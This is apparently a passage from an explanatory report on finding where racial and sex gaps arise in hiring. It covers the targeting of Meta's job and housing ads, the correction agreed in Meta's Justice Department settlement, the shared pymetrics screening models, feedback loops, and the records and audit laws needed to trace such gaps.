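Critics such as the legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann object to asking what would have happened if the same person had been another race. Some defenders reply that an experimenter can at least change what a decision-maker believes about someone's race. This answers the objection for experiments that change the name on a résumé, but not for questions about a person's education, which race may have shaped since childhood.

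An investigator can avoid much of the dispute by changing the procedure. Suppose the company hides names and photographs from its human screeners for a random half of applicants. Group 1's pass rate is 50 percent in both halves, while group 2's is 44 percent when these details are hidden and 40 percent when they are shown. Hiding them therefore narrows the gap from 10 points to 6. The investigator uses race only to sort applicants into groups, and so doesn't have to say what changing a person's race would mean. The remaining 6 points still need an explanation, and the investigator may have to draw a causal diagram to find it.

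### Who sees the advertisement

A platform's software often determines who hears about a job. On Meta's platforms, such as Facebook, advertisements compete in an auction for each chance to appear on someone's screen. An advertisement's value is the advertiser's bid times the predicted chance that the person will click or take some other action, plus a quality score. If the software predicts that men are more likely to click on an advertisement for a mechanic's job, more men will see it, even if the employer asked for a neutral audience.

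In 2022 Meta settled a discrimination case with the US Justice Department by agreeing to bring the audiences of housing advertisements closer to the people eligible to see them. The settlement measures the mismatch as

½ × Σ |eligible share − delivered share|

added up over groups. If men should get half of the views but get 40 percent, the mismatch is 0.1.

Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, tested Meta's correction with 36 pairs of identical advertisements, labeling one in each pair as housing to turn the correction on. In the 18 pairs that measured race, the racial mismatch exceeded 10 percent for every uncorrected advertisement but was below 10 percent for every corrected one, and below 5 percent for 15 of them. They couldn't see the true eligible shares, so they used the average audience of the corrected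 advertisements as the baseline. The corrected advertisements were therefore bound to look close to the baseline, but the consistent shift away from the uncorrected audiences is good evidence that the system has an effect.

Meta's correction reduced the number of people an advertisement reached by 9.8 percent on average and raised the price of reaching a thousand people by 12 percent. In four of six comparisons for a hair product aimed at black women, both groups saw less of the advertisement. The settlement's measure is also based on total views rather than the number of people reached, so Meta could satisfy it fully by showing a job advertisement once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman. Imana and colleagues instead split the budget between groups, which reached more people in every group at a lower cost than Meta's method.

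Meta voluntarily extended the correction to job advertisements, but it seems weaker there. When the researchers labeled the hair product advertisement as housing, black users made up 43 to 44 percent of its audience. When they labeled it as employment or credit, the share was 55 to 60 percent, close to the 60 to 65 percent without correction. This comparison used only one advertisement, repeated on three audiences.

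The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Meta discriminates by sex when it shows people job advertisements, as a lawyer for the women's rights organization Bureau Clara Wichmann explained in Anadolu Ajansı's *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi*. The campaign group Global Witness had earlier used real job listings with neutral wording and pictures, and found that Facebook showed them selectively by sex.

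### Several employers using one screening model

An applicant may also face the same screening software at several companies. For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) obtained records of 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. All the employers used pymetrics, a company that scores people on online games meant to measure traits such as planning and risk-taking.

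Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3 percent of white applicants and 52.5 percent of black applicants, a ratio of 0.90. But among positions with enough data, 10.6 percent had a statistically significant ratio below 0.8 for black applicants, and these positions received 26 percent of black applicants' applications. Pooling the positions hid the problem, much as final hiring rates did in Barcelona. About 60 percent of applicants hadn't stated their race, so the number of such positions could well be higher.

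The researchers also found that the models tended to reject the same people. Among applicants to four positions, 10 percent got no recommendation. The figure would be about 3 percent if each model independently rejected 41.8 percent of applicants, the average rate. Among applicants to ten positions, 4 percent got no recommendation, compared with almost none under the same assumption. In a simulation, applicants had to try 25 models to bring the risk of rejection by all of them below 0.1 percent, compared with 10 if the models' decisions were independent.

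Agreement between models isn't necessarily a fault, because they may all reject the same person for being unsuitable, as good judges would. Bommasani and colleagues compare their result with an experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large companies, whose rejections were close to independent. But the researchers had designed those applications to be equally appealing, which removed an ordinary reason for employers to agree. The pymetrics data contain no separate measure of how good applicants were, so they can't show how much of the agreement was deserved.

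Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt that shared models leave more people without jobs. If three people apply for two jobs, one will go without whether or not the employers share a ranking. Someone who comes second at one company may come first at the next, once the top candidate has been hired. They also show that a shared model can make it more or less likely that a whole group is excluded, depending on how biased the available models are.

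Their argument is convincing for the total number of jobs. It is less reassuring for a particular group if a widely used model has a fault, because the group's members then face the same fault at every employer that uses it. But Hedden and Raghavan point out that discrimination may be easier to find and correct in one model than in many. An investigator should therefore ask the supplier which other employers use the model and whether it shows the same gap there.

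### Feedback into the next model

The last stage can influence the first. Suresh and Guttag describe factories where managers watch one site more closely, find more worker errors there and then watch it even more. Suppose workers at two sites make errors in 5 percent of tasks, and inspectors check 100 tasks at the first site and 200 at the second. They find 5 errors at the first and 10 at the second. If the manager assigns the next 300 inspections in proportion to errors found, the sites again get 100 and 200, and the second site keeps recording twice as many errors. Dividing errors by inspections would show that the error rates are equal.

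A similar loop could arise in hiring. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees from random people in pymetrics's database. If a client hires mostly people the model recommends, and pymetrics later retrains it on those employees, the model's earlier recommendations will shape its new training data. Bommasani and colleagues did not test whether this happened. Corrections can also have later effects. Lydia Liu and colleagues showed in 2018 that lending more to a disadvantaged group can leave it worse off if too many of the new borrowers default and damage their credit records.

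A changing gap doesn't prove a feedback loop. In Barcelona, the difference between men's and women's shortlisting rates fell from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, with no documented retraining or deliberate intervention. The overall shortlisting rate also halved, from about 18 to 9 percent. Halving both sexes' rates would have reduced the gap only to about 3 points, so something else must also have changed, but the records don't show what.

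To look for a feedback loop, an employer can keep every version of its model and run them all on the same old applications. If the gap grows from version to version, the cause is a change in the model, because the applications are the same. The investigator can then check which hiring records were used to train each version. Hiring a few rejected applicants at random also adds evidence to the next version's training data that the old version would have excluded.

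### Records and access

Finding the stage at which a gap arises requires records that many organizations don't keep. Barcelona Activa had no record of its staff's search terms, their reasons for choosing candidates or the people the platform left out of its results. The platform let staff filter by sex and age, but nobody recorded whether they did. An organization that wants to trace a gap should keep at least the following records and give each applicant one code that links them across all stages.

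| Stage | Records to keep | What outside auditors usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising | Text, pictures, dates, target audience, budget and number of people reached | The platform's bids and predictions, and the race of the people reached |
| Application | Every application, including unfinished ones, and applicants' groups, stored where recruiters can't see them | People who never heard of the job or decided not to apply |
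| Screening | Qualifications, inputs, scores, cutoffs, search terms, filters and model version, for rejected people too | The supplier's matching rules, and the same person's results at other employers |
| Interview and offer | Questions, ratings, interviewer, reasons, and offers that people declined | How far recruiters relied on the software |
| After hiring | Performance, length of employment, and which records trained the next model | How rejected applicants would have performed |

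Applicants often don't state their group. In Barcelona, 24 percent of records were missing the applicant's gender. An investigator should treat applicants who don't state their group as a separate category and report their pass rate at every stage, because the gap among those who do may differ from the gap among all applicants.

Even official reviewers can see little. The company that checks Meta's compliance receives totals that Meta has calculated, recomputes the mismatch and compares it with the target. It runs no test advertisements and gets no information on costs. Outsiders can fill some of this gap. Imana and colleagues did so using only the tools available to any advertiser, but they had to estimate race from users' locations. Researchers who send out invented applications can see employers' replies but not the software behind them. Those who study one employer can't see what happened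 to the same person elsewhere.

Audit laws often cover only one stage of the decision process. New York City requires employers to commission yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools, but not of the rest of the hiring process. Galdón-Clavell cites a study of 391 employers in which only 5 percent had posted an audit, and 96 percent of the posted audits reported ratios above 0.8. According to Bommasani and colleagues, the city's guidance also appears to let a supplier merge data from many employers, which could conceal gaps like those at pymetrics. By December 2027, the EU's AI Act will require suppliers of high-risk systems, including hiring software, to monitor them after sale. But employers hold much of the necessary data, such as which applicants were shortlisted. Galdón-Clavell recommends that public agencies agree on access to documents, test results and operating data before they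 buy a system, while they can still choose another supplier.
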